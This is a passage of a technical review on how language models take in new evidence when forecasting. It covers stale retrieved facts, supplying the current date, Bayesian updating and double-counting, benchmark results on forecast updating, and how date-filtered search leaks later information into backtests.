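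Newer models also have this problem. In *Task Matters* (2025), GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on questions meant to be answered from a document when the document contradicted its weights than when it did not, the largest drop of any model tested. In the same experiments, when a task called for a model's own knowledge, models relied more on their weights as the document became less plausible. This is sensible when the document is false, but true news can also be implausible. If models treat news the same way, they may discount the reports that should change their forecasts most.

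### Old and new versions side by side

Stores usually hold the outdated article as well as the new one. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tests this case with a reform that changed thousands of facts on one day. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam cut its provinces from 63 to 34, abolished its districts and replaced about 10,000 local units, or wards, with about 3,300. Official tables show which new unit each old one joined, so the right answers are known, and places the reform left unchanged serve as controls.

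Seven small models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) whose weights did not include the reform gave outdated answers 2 to 19% of the time when given only a passage from after the reform. Adding an old passage raised this to between 14 and 30%, and stating the date of each passage lowered it by at most 4 percentage points. Five models whose weights did include the reform gave outdated answers no more than 5% of the time with both passages. Those five also came from other developers or were much larger, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to what was in the weights.

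The form of a passage also mattered. When the new passage was a Wikipedia excerpt and the old one was a tidy sentence generated from a table, the small models gave outdated answers 32 to 62% of the time, and the other five models up to 16%. In a real store, the clearest statement of a fact may well be out of date.

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, found that even leading reasoning models sometimes answer with an old value when both the old and the new one are in the context. In open models, they could still recover the new value from the model's internal numbers when it answered with the old one. They traced the error to attention, the part of the calculation that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. When the model answered, attention gave the old value more weight than the new one.

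A model can also recognise that information is outdated and still act on it. *STALE* (2026) tests agents that keep notes on earlier conversations. Qwen3.5-27B scored 76% at recognising that a note was no longer valid, but 39% at acting on the new situation.

### Telling a model what day it is

The simplest way to make a model use newer information is to tell it the date. Phan and Nguyen tested 67 models on short questions about the reform without supplying any documents, and at least 20 of them had the new map in their weights. When asked which province an old address is in, with no date given, 14 of these 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. When the question began "as of" with a month after the reform, several of them did so 100% of the time. The weights held both maps, and without a date the models mostly answered from the old one. An old address is an ambiguous test,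 because a user who names an abolished district may want the old province. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 seem to have interpreted the question that way, since they gave the new province when the question used a ward's new name. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of new names that had also existed before the reform.

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found the same thing with office-holders in four open models. In 4 to 10% of the changes of office examined, the model rated the earlier holder as more probable even though the later one was in its weights. Adding a line with the date corrected 61 to 81% of these cases.

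The position of the date matters. Developers normally put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. With the date there and reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68 to 100% of addresses. With reasoning on, GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 still did so for 70 to 78%. When the question itself included an "as of" date and reasoning was on, seven of eight models never gave the old province alone. A tool that returns the date helped little, because five of six models never called it with reasoning off. These comparisons rest on 80 addresses and single runs, and the researchers planned them after seeing the main results, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. A date can also make a model overcorrect. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 began to assign places that the reform had not affected to neighbouring provinces.

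A model that gives the right date when asked may still write as if it were another year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* compared the year a model gives when asked with the year at which its verbs switch from past to future. After "In 2027 there", for example, predicting "was" places 2027 in the past, while "will" places it in the future. In 13 models with no training as assistants, the switch came within about ten months of the training cutoff, on average. The researchers then set the current year in the system prompt, testing every year from 1900 to 2250. A small version of OLMo 2, which they had trained to use such a prompt, named the stated year 94.6% of the time, but its verbs switched at that year only 1.7% of the time. For the larger Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 100% and 53%.

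The experiment didn't test forecasts, but it fits the behaviour of the search model from the previous section, which treated the 2024 American election as still to come despite the date in its prompt. For a forecasting prompt, the cautious choice is to put the as-of date in the question and label each article with its own date.

Sometimes the model gets a date that the user never wrote. According to *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), five of six open models insert the current date from the computer's clock whenever they format a conversation, unless someone overrides it. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that companies that host models also insert the date. Qwen3, reached through the service OpenRouter with an empty system prompt and no internet access, could state the day's date. If a researcher asks in September for a forecast as of June, the model may therefore receive two conflicting dates.

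### Changes that the question does not mention

Even a model that relies on its documents and has the right date can miss a change if it doesn't search for it. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested eight leading models with web search on recent deaths and departures from office. For each event, the researchers wrote a direct question and a request that depended on the event without mentioning it. For the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March 2026, the direct question is whether he is alive, and the request is for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword to a new book. The researchers kept a request only if the model had recommended the person every time with search turned off. If the model then left the name out with search on, that was good evidence that it had found the news.

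At high reasoning effort, nearly all the systems answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly. Accuracy on the indirect requests was lower by a median of 27.5 points at high effort and 40.5 points at low effort. For people who had left office, the drops were 15.0 and 18.7 points, perhaps because models are more inclined to check whether somebody still holds a post. In most configurations, missing searches caused more than three quarters of the failures on deaths. At low effort, GPT-5.4 ran no search for 58.5% of the indirect requests about deaths. At high effort, it ran a search for 97.5% of them and did better than every other model.

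Forecasting questions often depend on facts that they don't state. Someone may ask whether the minister's housing bill will pass by December without knowing that the minister resigned in April. A search for the bill may turn up the resignation, or it may return only articles about housing. A program is less likely to miss the resignation if it runs a separate search on every person and institution the question names, even those whose position seems settled.

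## From a new article to a changed probability

When a search finds that the minister has resigned, the forecast is easy, but most news is weaker evidence. For example, a coalition partner's demand for a resignation makes it more likely that the minister will go, and the model has to estimate how much more likely. Bayes' rule describes how to calculate the change, and researchers have measured how well language models follow it.

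### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 30% means odds of 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.43. Under Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds by multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event will happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event won't happen.

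Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a minister will leave office by 31 December, then reads that a coalition partner has demanded the minister's resignation. The forecaster judges that such a demand comes in 40% of cases where the minister leaves and 10% of cases where the minister stays. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the new odds are 30/70 × 4 = 1.71, and the new probability is 1.71 ÷ 2.71, or 63%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 such ministers, 30 leave and 70 stay. The demand comes for 12 of those who leave and 7 of those who stay, and 12 out of 19 is 63%.

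A dramatic report can have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Ministers in trouble nearly always deny that they will resign, whether or not they are about to, so a denial should hardly change the forecast. The effect of a ratio also depends on the starting probability. A ratio of 4 raises a 30% forecast to 63%, but a 90% forecast only to 97%.

### Counting the same news twice

The next morning a second newspaper carries the story. If the forecaster multiplies by 4 again, the odds become 6.86 and the probability 87%. But if the second newspaper has reprinted the first one's agency copy, it would have done so whatever the minister's fate, and the correct forecast is still 63%. Each new item needs a likelihood ratio that takes the earlier items as given:

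P(second report | first report, minister leaves) ÷ P(second report | first report, minister stays)

For a reprint, this is 1. If a second reporter has confirmed the demand with another party official, it might be 1.5, because the first report is then less likely to be wrong. That would raise the forecast to 72%.

Zhao and Welsch remove copies from the store, which prevents the simplest form of this error. Rewritten versions and opinion columns about the same demand remain, and the model has to recognise that they contain little new evidence.

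### Why changes should not be predictable

In the example, the chance that the demand comes at all is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 19%. If it does not come, 18 of the remaining 81 ministers leave, so the forecast should fall from 30% to 22%. The average of the two possible forecasts, 0.19 × 63% + 0.81 × 22%, is exactly 30%. This holds for any evidence:

expected next forecast = current forecast

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. A forecaster who expects their forecast next week to be 40%, on average, already has reason to say 40% today. Small drifts are still normal. Here the forecast falls by 8 points about four times in five, and the occasional 33-point rise balances these falls.

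He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a test. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reasoned step by step about questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. Another model read each step and rated the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a line:

change in belief = β₁ × starting belief + β₀ + error

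For a coherent forecaster, β₁ is zero. A positive β₁ means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, so the model becomes surer of whatever it believed at the start. On forecasting questions, β₁ was positive in all 18 combinations of model and prompt, significantly so in 15, and averaged 0.037 per reasoning step. Six of the 18 used a prompt that told the model to stick to its first view. Combinations with a larger β₁ also had worse Brier scores, and at a β₁ of about 0.04 the forecasts were worse than always saying 0.5. When two copies of a model debated the question instead, no β₁ on forecasting questions differed significantly from zero.

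He and colleagues point out that the models in this experiment reasoned without outside evidence. The experiment therefore doesn't show how models respond to an article, but it does show a danger in long reasoning. A model that grows more confident each time it repeats its own arguments is making much the same mistake as a forecaster who counts reprints of an article as new evidence.

A related check uses four probabilities from a model: that the minister leaves, that the inquiry finds wrongdoing, that the minister leaves if it does, and that the minister leaves if it doesn't. The first should equal the average of the last two, weighted by the chance of each finding. According to *OpenForecaster*, a post about the model trained in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, training on forecasting questions reduced violations of this check by 18% or 19%, depending on the measure.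 But violations of a simpler rule, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, rose by 46% or 37%.

### EvolveCast: comparing models with a crowd

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* directly tests how models respond to news, using a benchmark called EvolveCast. The benchmark takes yes-or-no Metaculus questions with at least 100 human forecasts each and compares the change in a model's forecast with the change in the crowd's.

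To find relevant news, the researchers treated each new comment under a question as a sign that something had happened. They searched for articles from the week before the comment and kept the one whose text was most similar to it, which gave 1,613 question-news pairs. Each model forecast twice, first after a prompt with the question and the date it opened, then after a prompt with the date of the news and a short snippet of it.

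The six models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. Three were DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models, and three were ordinary models of the same size and family. The direction score is the share of pairs on which the model and the crowd both moved up, both moved down or both stayed still.

| Model | Direction score, from stated probabilities | Direction score, from word probabilities |
|---|---|---|
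| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 0.34 | 0.33 |

These scores do not support the paper's conclusion that models often get the direction right. Picking one of three labels at random gives 0.33 on average, and four of the six models did worse than this, while the other two barely beat it. The scoring is probably part of the cause. For stated probabilities, any change in the crowd's forecast counted as a move, however small, but the models answered on a scale from 1 to 10. If the crowd went from 42% to 43%, a model that sensibly stayed at 4 was marked wrong.

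Models did better when they only had to choose whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B then scored 0.49 and the 7B Qwen version scored 0.47, which is better than random choice but wrong more than half the time. Both models also heavily favoured "still", the label for no change. The paper doesn't give the score for always choosing the most common label, so some of the improvement may come from choosing a common label often.

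The paper describes the models' shifts as much smaller than the crowd's. Its tables report the average squared difference between the two shifts, which is the same whether a model moves too little or too much. For stated probabilities it was 0.023 to 0.027, or a typical gap of about 0.16. The researchers also rescaled the crowd's probabilities, so that 0.9 became 0.70, which makes the sizes of the shifts hard to compare. The clearest result is that every model's forecast was further from the crowd's after the news than before it.

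Adding all the earlier news did not help. Including every update since the question opened lowered the direction score of DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B from 0.34 to 0.30, or from 0.49 to 0.44 when the prompt asked only for the direction. The 7B model also got worse, and the smallest hardly changed. With more headlines, the two larger models more often reported a change when the crowd's forecast had not changed. They seem to have treated each headline as a reason to change the forecast, and reprinted articles can cause the same error. Telling the models the crowd's current forecast did not measurably help either.

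### Is the crowd the right standard?

The advantage of scoring forecasts against the crowd's probabilities is that they vary less than outcomes do, so a modest number of questions can reveal small effects. The paper instead argues that scoring against outcomes penalizes sensible uncertainty, since a forecaster who gives 20% to something that then happens may have reasoned perfectly. That is true of a single question, but over many questions the forecaster who states the right probabilities gets the best expected Brier score.

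The crowd's shift has several weaknesses as a standard. It is measured from the opening of the question to the date of the news, and people may have read hundreds of articles over that period, while the model in the main test had one snippet. A crowd forecast also changes when new people join, and it lags when earlier forecasters don't return. The test also penalizes differences in starting probability. If a model at 90% and a crowd at 30% both apply a likelihood ratio of 4, they move by 7 and 33 points, and the test records a large error even though both updated equally on the evidence. Comparing changes in the logarithm of the odds would avoid this. As evidence that the crowd is reliable, the paper reports that about half of the observed frequencies lay within a 90% interval around perfect calibration, but about nine in ten would if the crowd were perfectly calibrated.

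Newer and larger models, scored against outcomes, look better. *Forecast-Dojo* had 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, forecast 230 Polymarket events from March to May 2026 at several dates each. They could search news up to each date. Between the first and last third of an event's life, their average Brier score fell from 0.670 to 0.606, on that benchmark's scale of 0 to 2. Without search it stayed near 0.769. The gains came mostly when there was news. Between consecutive dates, the score improved by 0.007 where the least new evidence had appeared and by 0.071 where the most had. The market, however, improved from 0.597 to 0.438 over the same period, two and a half times as much as the models did. (It may have drawn on information that the news archive lacked.)

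### A forecast with a written summary of evidence

EvolveCast gave its models a set of headlines but no method for combining them. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) provides one with the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, a system that runs an ordinary frozen model in a loop. At each step, the model reads what it has so far and returns its next action, such as a web search, and a belief state containing a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. The model must also explain why its probability changed. The program carries out the action and adds the result to what the model reads at the next step, for up to ten steps. It then averages the probabilities from five independent runs.

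One run went as follows. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before 1 July 2025.

| Step | Probability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | No information yet |
| 1 | 0.05 | Attempts to rename places usually fail |
| 2 | 0.65 | The president had signed an order, and Google Maps had changed its label |
| 3–9 | 0.65 | Further searches settled nothing |
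| 10 | 0.28 | The site uses fixed map images, which take years to update |

The site did not make the change. The five runs averaged 0.57, so the other four did worse on average. This run also shows why Murphy calls the method only loosely Bayesian. Going from 0.05 to 0.65 implies evidence about 35 times as likely under "yes" as under "no", but the model never estimated such a ratio. The final drop of 0.37 came without a new search result. The model had already found signs that the maps were fixed images, but only took them into account when it had to submit a forecast.

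To measure what the belief state adds, Murphy ran the same loop with and without it on 400 pairs of question and date from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. Half the questions came from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and half asked whether a data series, such as a share price, would rise. The score is the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √average Brier score)

Higher is better, and always saying 0.5 gives 50.

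| Model | Without belief state | Change with belief state | Change on market questions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.2 | +3.0 | +5.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 70.3 | +2.0 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

Nearly all the gain came on market questions, where the prompt already contained the crowd's forecast. That forecast alone scored 81.5. Without the belief state, all three models scored between 78.9 and 80.4, so their own research made their forecasts worse than the one they were given. With the belief state, the two Gemini models scored 84.2 and 83.1. Their five runs also agreed more closely, and for Gemini-3.1-Pro the typical spread between runs fell from 0.094 to 0.030. The belief state may mainly keep a model from moving away from a good initial forecast, and GPT-5.4 perhaps moved away less even without it. Murphy does not claim to know the cause.

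Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, tried the same method with another model, GLM-4.5-Air. The Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.671 on Forecast-Dojo's questions. On FutureX, a second benchmark, it improved only slightly, from 0.612 to 0.592, and accuracy did not improve.

### Full memory, short memory and explicit sums

A model that keeps a written summary may not need the material it summarizes. Murphy compared the full system, which keeps every search result and earlier belief state in the context, with a shortened version that keeps only the latest belief state and the latest result. On 92 questions that both versions completed, the shortened one scored 75.1 and the full one 72.7. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to +4.4, so it is unclear which is better. The shortened version did submit a forecast more often, in 199 of 200 runs against 191.

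A summary of past evidence should include the amount of evidence as well as the probability, because a prediction based on little evidence should move more when new evidence arrives. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses of an unfamiliar coin should give heads a 50% chance, and so should someone who has seen twenty in forty. After one more head, the first should move to 60% and the second only to 51%. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used such coins to test nine open models of 8 to 397 billion weights. Each model received 64 tosses, either as a full list or as a summary of the counts, followed by 16 new tosses. The researchers used the change in each model's prediction to work out how much weight, measured in tosses, it had given the old evidence.

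The list and the summary should each have counted as 64 tosses. The list counted as 20 to 53, depending on the model, and the summary as 9 to 151. Larger models were no closer. Summarising the same evidence could therefore make it too easy or too hard to overturn. When the models reasoned first and wrote out the counts, both forms counted as 58 to 67 tosses. The models also followed the written counts when these were wrong, so an error in a summary can persist. News is messier than coin tosses, but the result suggests that a forecaster's notes should list the separate pieces of evidence, with dates and sources.

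Another option is to apply Bayes' rule literally and leave the model only the likelihoods. Murphy tested this on 80 of the questions. For each search result, Gemini-3-Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the result would be if the answer were yes, and again if it were no. With ratings r₁ and r₀, the program updated the logarithm of the odds:

log new odds = log old odds + α × log[(r₁ + 0.5) ÷ (r₀ + 0.5)]

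Ratings of 8 and 2 give a likelihood ratio of 3.4. The factor α makes each update smaller, because successive search results often report the same facts, and multiplying their full ratios would count those facts more than once. With α at 0.35, the best value for the strongest variant, the ratio of 3.4 shrinks to 1.5.

This method scored 65.7, against 63.1 for ignoring the evidence and 70.4 for the belief state, with the same search results in each case. Murphy chose α on the same 80 questions, which favours the explicit method, but it still scored lower than the belief state. Asking the model directly for the ratio was worse, and often gave evidence the wrong sign. The rule is sound, but it needs accurate likelihoods for whole pages of text, and the model could not supply them. The ratings also give little information about how far one page repeats another.

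### Keeping later information out

These results come from questions about the past, so they are only as good as the barriers against leakage. The questions date from 26 October and 9 November 2025, after the stated training cutoffs of all three models. Four further checks cover the search:

- The search engine returns only pages dated before the forecast.
- A second model reads each result and removes those that mention later events, whatever date the page carries.
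- Tools that fetch data, such as share prices, stop at the forecast date.
- The program blocks web addresses that could show how the question was settled.

Murphy then had a different model, Grok 4.1 Fast, go through 2,272 search results. By its count, 341 contained later information, and the second check had removed 320 of them. About 1.5% of the results that reached the forecaster were leaks, and they affected 14 of the 76 questions that used web search. The second check also removed 577 clean results, or 30% of the total clean ones. In one case it mistook a general description of Dijon's weather in June 2025 for an observation made that month. Grok also made an error, flagging a page because of the title of a link. No person checked Grok's verdicts, and the audit doesn't show how much the leaks changed the forecasts.

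### Training a model to forecast

Developers can also train a model to turn evidence into better probabilities. The model practices on old news. It receives a question and some evidence, states a probability, and gets a reward that depends on the outcome. This differs from the further training that Öncel and colleagues carried out, which put later events into the weights and which a developer has to repeat as more events happen. After training to forecast, the model still has to get facts about new questions from the store.

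The post *OpenForecaster* explains that a model can practice forecasting on any event after its training cutoff, including events that have already happened, so practice material is plentiful. In an early example, *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* trained a model with 14 billion weights on prediction-market questions and news headlines, and it matched or beat the accuracy of much stronger models such as OpenAI's o1.

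Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters, did this on a larger scale with the AI company Thinking Machines in 2026. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how they trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?". Each prompt included a summary of what search agents had found about the question. The model described several scenarios for when the event might happen, and a program converted them into a probability. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, training raised the model's score on a Metaculus test set from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models. This is like raising the typical probability given to the true outcome from 0.65 to 0.69.

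Without the research and the scenario tool, the same training gained only 3 points, and the model never reached the starting level of the version with research. Practice therefore did not replace current information. The test may also overstate the gain from training with research, because the practice questions run to December 2025 and the test questions come from the second quarter of that year. Research summaries for the later practice questions may have mentioned how events in the test period turned out.

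Ye and colleagues avoided this by training on forecasts up to February 2026 and testing on events from March to May. Their system, AlphaBet, trains GLM-4.5-Air to search and forecast, and revisits the same event at several dates. The Brier score on Forecast-Dojo's questions fell from 0.731 to 0.626, but only fell to 0.668 when each event appeared at a single date. Revisiting an event helped most on forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome.

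Several readers made forecasts from the articles the original model had found and from those the trained model had found. Every reader scored better with the trained model's articles, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. When both models read the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning articles into a probability. But the trained model was also 0.035 better with no articles, which suggests that more than half of the 0.06 came from a better starting forecast and the rest from better use of evidence.

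The way developers calculate the reward can undo the benefit. A common method has the model answer a question several times, compares each answer's score with the group average, and divides by the spread of the scores. Ye and colleagues prove that this division changes which probability gets the highest reward. When the answers to a yes-or-no question differ only slightly, their formula implies that the division roughly squares the odds that get the highest reward. Training then pushes a model that rightly says 60% (odds of 1.5) towards 69% (odds of 2.25), as if it had started at 50% and counted its evidence twice. In their experiments, the division made probabilities too extreme and hardly affected accuracy. Mantic also left out the division.

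### When to recompute a forecast

A forecast that stands for months needs revising whenever something happens whose likelihood ratio is not close to 1. A new article in the store about the question, or about any person or institution it names, should trigger a revision. A scheduled event, such as a vote or the publication of an inquiry, should also trigger one, even if the store holds no report of the result.

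A probability can also change because time passes. Suppose a minister has a 30% chance of leaving within six months, at a constant risk. If the minister is still in office three months later, with no new signs of trouble, the chance of leaving in the remaining three months is 16%. A forecast updated only when news arrives would stay at 30%. Recalculating periodically, perhaps weekly, prevents this error.

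Whether a model should start from its old forecast or afresh is less clear. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from late December 2025 to March 2026 day by day while agents updated their forecasts on 330 questions. GPT-5.5's final top answer was right on 24.8% of them. It got 31.2% right when it researched each question separately and from scratch one day before the outcome, and 17.9% when it received no new articles after the first day. Updating therefore improved accuracy only about half as much as fresh research did. Part of the gap may be because the updating agent had hundreds of questions to manage and could leave one untouched for weeks.

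Old forecasts also acted as anchors. Several agents were given the weakest model's poor opening forecasts, and none recovered enough to beat making no forecast at all, though the stronger agents did so from their own starting points. The agents also did worse without their notes. In *AlphaBet*, starting afresh at each date was slightly better than carrying a notebook forward (0.626 against 0.630), and in *Forecast-Dojo* a notebook improved the Brier score of six models and worsened that of the other six. A cautious design would keep dated evidence from one forecast to the next, but have the model form its new probability before it sees the old one.

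Some changes between two calculations are only noise. Single runs of Gemini-3.1-Pro without a belief state have a spread of 0.094, so the averages of two sets of five runs will typically differ by about 0.06 even if the evidence is the same. A move from 0.40 to 0.44 would then be within the noise. With the belief state, the spread is 0.030 and the typical difference is about 0.02.

The price of a forecast depends heavily on the model and how much it searches. In *Forecast-Dojo*, GPT-5.5 cost $5.85 per forecast when it started from scratch and $3.90 with a notebook. Across five commercial models, the notebook cut the cost by 8% to 33%, and it saved the most when little had happened since the last forecast. Murphy's system cost about $250 for 400 questions, or roughly 60 cents per question for five runs.

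| Schedule for one question over 90 days | GPT-5.5, afresh | GPT-5.5, notebook | Murphy's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | $527 | $351 | $56 |
| Every week (13 forecasts) | $76 | $51 | $8 |
| On 8 dates with relevant news | $47 | $31 | $5 |

These calculations apply the average price to every date and leave out the cost of monitoring the news. Monitoring can be cheap, because a program can search for each name in the question whenever new articles are added to the store. The search should also cover people the question implies but doesn't name, such as the minister in charge of the housing bill.

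## Rebuilding what was known on a past date

Most of the tests in the previous section were backtests, in which a model forecasts events whose outcomes the researchers already know. Their main advantage is speed. *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), a post by FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, explains that developers who change a prompt and enter a live tournament wait months to learn whether the change helped. By then the news, the questions and the competitors have changed too. Testing the change on FutureSearch's set of 1,907 settled questions takes a few hours and costs about $2,000. The old and new versions answer the same questions from the same documents, which makes small differences visible. The company's own system beat the best single-model agent in its comparison by 0.010 on a scale like the Brier score, give or take about 0.003.

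A backtest of updating is fair only if the forecaster has the same information it would have had on the as-of date. Suppose the as-of date is 30 June and the question is whether the minister will still be in office on 31 December. The model's training must have ended before 30 June, and the store must hold only what people could read by then. Somebody must also have been able to ask the question in June without knowing how the year turned out.

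The requirement on training is becoming harder to meet. Paleka and colleagues point out that cutoffs are moving closer to release dates and that new models arrive faster, so fewer settled questions fall between a model's cutoff and the present. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, built a test from questions asked in October 2025. By the following April, Claude Opus 4.7, with a cutoff of January 2026, already seemed to be using later knowledge on it. (The next section deals with leakage through the weights.)

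### How the future gets into old pages

Google and other search engines let users limit results to pages from before a given date, and many backtests rely on this filter. But a search engine gives each web address a single date, even if the text there comes from many dates. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Yahoo Finance page with a company's past share prices. Its address and recorded date stay the same, but its table always runs up to the present, so a model being tested can look up the highest price on a certain day instead of predicting it.

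*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) collects other cases. One question, as of November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The date filter let through a missile database that went online in 2017 and whose editors kept adding launches until 2023. It also let through a 2016 article with a list of related stories beside it, one of them about a December 2023 launch. Comments and advertisements can also reveal later information.

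Page dates can also be wrong. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo among pages from January to September 2024 and got one dated 14 January that reported the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October.

A document can also reveal the answer by leaving an event out. For a 2021 question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the filter returned a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025 that listed no such war.

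Even when every page is old and unaltered, today's search engine can leak later information through the order in which it ranks them. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had reason to look up until the Covid-19 pandemic. A search for "October 7" before 2022 returned articles about conflict in the Middle East, while one for "June 18" returned mostly neutral pages about the date. The researchers can't prove that hindsight caused these rankings, but it is a likely explanation. In the minister's case, an obscure March report about an expenses claim might rank first because the claim led to a resignation in October, and checking the report's text would not reveal this leak.

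One remedy is to rank articles by matching words, using word counts taken only from documents older than the as-of date. Another is to use an encoder from that time. Either method may find worse articles than a modern search engine would.

Databases have a similar problem. In 2002 the energy company Enron drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many financial databases no longer hold the original figures. A model that forecasts from the revised figures has information that investors lacked in 2001.

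### How often date filters fail

El Lahib and colleagues measured the failure rate on 393 settled questions from Metaculus tournaments. For each question, a model wrote 10 to 20 search queries, and the researchers collected about 100 pages from Google with its date filter set to the day the question opened. They repeated this with DuckDuckGo, which gave usable results for 389 questions. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, read each page alongside the question and its answer, and rated any information from after the opening date from 0 (none, or irrelevant) to 4 (reveals the answer).

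About a third of the pages contained information from after the cutoff (33.2% on Google and 34.5% on DuckDuckGo). Much of it was harmless, but a forecaster reads many pages, and one harmful page can be enough to contaminate its forecast.

| Questions with at least one page that contained | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| A weak hint or more | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Strong evidence or more | 71.0% | 81.2% |
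| The answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Human raters checked 134 of the pages and gave the same rating as the model on 76% of them, counting 0 and 1 as the same rating. Most disagreements were by one step. The percentages are therefore approximate, but they are far too high to be explained by rating errors.

On both engines, the share of pages containing later information fell from 46 to 48% for cutoffs in 2021 or 2022 to about 27% for cutoffs in 2025. Pages have had less time to change since a recent cutoff. A researcher can reduce leakage by choosing a recent as-of date, but at 27% the filter is still unusable on its own.

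To test how leaks affect scores, the researchers had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 using different selections of the Google pages.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 |
| Only pages rated 0 | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Weak hints or more | 9.6 | 0.128 |
| Strong evidence or more | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Only pages that reveal the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 |

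Pages without leaks did not help this model. A backtest that relied on the date filter could therefore have shown a large benefit from retrieval that came entirely from leaks.

The gain of 0.134 may overstate the effect of leaks on an ordinary system. All 93 questions had some page that revealed the answer, and the model read only the leaky pages, whereas an ordinary system would mix them with dozens of clean ones. If the gain applied to the 41% of questions whose answers leaked on Google, and leaks had no effect on the rest, the average score would improve by about 0.055. That is still more than four times the gap of 0.012 that Liptay and colleagues found between the two best agents in their test. The same model rated the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages in the same way both times.

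### Questions that nobody would have asked

The choice of questions in a backtest can reveal their answers before any search takes place. Suppose that in October a researcher collects questions written in June that have already been settled. If one of them is "Will the minister leave office by 31 December?", the answer must be yes, because "no" could not be settled until the end of the year. Paleka and colleagues give the example "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?", which by 2025 could only have settled as "no". They found that this kind of deduction was possible for at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and at least 10% in another. Researchers can avoid the problem by including only questions whose answers would be known by the time of the test whatever happened, but this leaves fewer questions.

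Questions that a model writes from news articles, as in Daily Oracle, have a deeper bias toward the answer yes, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. Suppose 1,000 events, such as a particular minister resigning or a particular factory closing, each have a 10% chance of happening in some country next month, and 100 of them happen. Newspapers report 80 of these. They also report 10 of the 900 that did not happen, perhaps because people had expected those events. A program that writes one question per article produces 90 questions, and the answer to 80 of them, or 89%, is yes.

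| Forecaster | Brier score on the 90 questions | Brier score on all 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Always says 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.73 |

On questions drawn from the news, the forecaster who knows the true chance of each event scores far worse than the one who leans toward yes. A common fix is to alter some questions slightly so that their answer becomes no. When half the answers are yes and half are no, both forecasters score 0.41, so leaning toward yes no longer helps. But the forecaster who knows the true chances still scores worse than someone who always answers 0.5.

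This bias can also make a model seem to weigh new evidence well when it is only raising its forecast every time it finds an article on the subject, because a search is more likely to turn up articles about events that went on to happen.

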